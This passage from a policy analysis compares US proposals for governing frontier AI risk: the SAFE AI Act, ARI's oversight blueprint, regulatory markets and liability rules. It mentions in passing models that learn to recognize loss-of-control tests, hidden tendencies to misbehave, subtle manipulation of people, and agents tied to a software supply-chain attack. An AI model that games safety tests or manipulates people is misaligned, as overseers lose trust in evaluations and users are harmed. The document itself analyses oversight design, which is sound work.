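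The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI for the federal government, set a new kind of limit on how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but a limit on capabilities would be harder to enforce because Anthropic's models have already reached the top of the company's best task-based tests for automated research.

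Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. A company that releases a new model every three months would release six in those 18 months.

### Public minimums and outside checks

ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, explains in more detail who could set a public criterion. The proposal would apply to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would still write a safety framework, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for it in five areas: weapons capable of mass harm, cyber offence, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control.

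Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework (compliance assurance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). Suppose the federal minimum were safeguards that stop 95% of expert attempts at misuse, and a developer's safeguards stopped only 93%. Examiners could fault the developer for noncompliance if it had promised 95% in its framework, or fault the framework as inadequate if the developer had promised only "strong safeguards".

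The regulator would update the standards periodically, using developers' practices, government analysis and independent research. It could change the technical requirements but could not reduce the public's margin of safety. This rule would stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments once the regulator had made them part of the minimum. It would also require a way to compare safety margins across different tests. If a new test for loss of control replaces one that models have learned to recognize, it may be unclear whether 98% on the new test indicates a larger safety margin than 99% on the old one.

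ARI's proposal would let one developer's stronger safety measures raise the minimum required of all developers. That could discourage a company from demonstrating an expensive safeguard that it might later have to use on every model. But a company that already has the safeguard may welcome a rule that forces its rivals to pay for one too.

The government would conduct every examination at first, and private verifiers could help only after it certified that enough competent ones existed. In the next phase, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each area of risk. In the last phase, the government would assign a second verifier to replace its own examination in most cases. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, so that verifiers depend less on pleasing them. Only the government could judge adequacy or impose penalties. This arrangement protects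 the standard from private interests, but it requires a public agency with enough skilled staff to examine every covered developer from the start.

ARI also proposes emergency orders to halt a model's development or use. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Congress would have to renew the whole system after nine years.

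*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes "regulatory markets", an idea Hadfield developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The government would set outcomes and license competing private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would choose one of these regulators and follow its technical requirements. Hadfield thinks current rules have a democratic deficit, because companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and a technical deficit, because there is no established science for testing models or making them safe.

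The required outcome could be that self-driving vehicles have fewer accidents than human drivers, or that an AI model does not increase the risk of a non-state group developing a biological weapon above the risk from existing non-AI tools. Private regulators would compete to find better tests and safeguards, and the government could withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to meet the outcome.

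This division of labor is attractive because the government decides on values and leaves the engineering to specialists. But developers would choose their own regulator and would often prefer a lenient one. The government can correct this for cars by counting accidents, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to show which private regulators were too lenient. It would have to judge their testing methods, which requires the technical knowledge it was supposed to get from the market.

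### Paying for harm afterward

Liability rules do not require the government to specify a safe failure rate in advance. The developer pays if its model causes harm and the victim can establish legal responsibility. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described an October 2026 House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

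Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to examine the developer's procedures. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. That gives developers a reason to follow the standards, but courts would encourage symbolic compliance if they accepted well-documented procedures too readily.

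Courts can also demand more than the industry's usual practice. In a 1932 American case, a court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although many other tugboats also lacked one. A receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason similarly about an AI company that left its monitors off during a dangerous test, even if its rivals did the same.

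Liability works worst for catastrophes, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and its developer has $100 billion in assets, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million. A $200 million precaution that eliminated the risk would greatly benefit society, but it would cost the developer more than it expected to save. Kierans and colleagues describe the same gap between damage and liability in nuclear power, where US law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get compensation quickly but does not limit the damage from a meltdown.

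Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but only up to the amount insurers will cover. Victims also have to know whose AI harmed them. Tracing the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents took four months, and people subtly manipulated by an AI system may never realize it. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, so victims there still depend largely on other liability laws.

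### Who sets the acceptable risk, and who can measure it

| Design | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Whether anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Principles that become rules | The developer at first, under supervision, and the regulator later | Only after the regulator writes a rule that includes a measurable result |
| Statistical certification | A public authority, before the test | For some narrow systems and moderate failure rates, but not yet for general-purpose models |
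| Human benchmark | Experts, regulators and courts, by comparison with competent people | Yes for accidents or diagnostic errors, but otherwise mainly through expert opinion |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, model by model | Only if the approval criteria include a reliable test |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Mostly the developer, unless the government blocks the model | Evaluators can measure capabilities, but there is no binding standard to compare them with |
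| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government | Dangerous abilities and safeguard failures, more easily than a hidden tendency to misbehave |
| ARI's blueprint | The federal regulator, which may not reduce the margin of safety | The same, with the added difficulty of comparing old and new tests |
| Hadfield's regulatory markets | The government, while private regulators decide how to achieve it | Yes for frequent accidents, but much less for rare catastrophes |
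| Liability | The developer under strict liability, or a court after the harm under negligence | Courts can often measure the harm, but not how likely it was beforehand |

Most of these designs would transfer the decision about acceptable risk from the developer to a public body, but none provides a reliable way to measure the probability of a catastrophe. Regulators could start with something narrower that they can measure, such as how often a model's safeguards block expert testers who try to get help with a weapon. Experts may disagree about how much blocking 95% of attempts reduces the risk of an actual attack, but they could still agree on whether a model had reached that rate if the regulator had fixed the test and the number of attempts beforehand.
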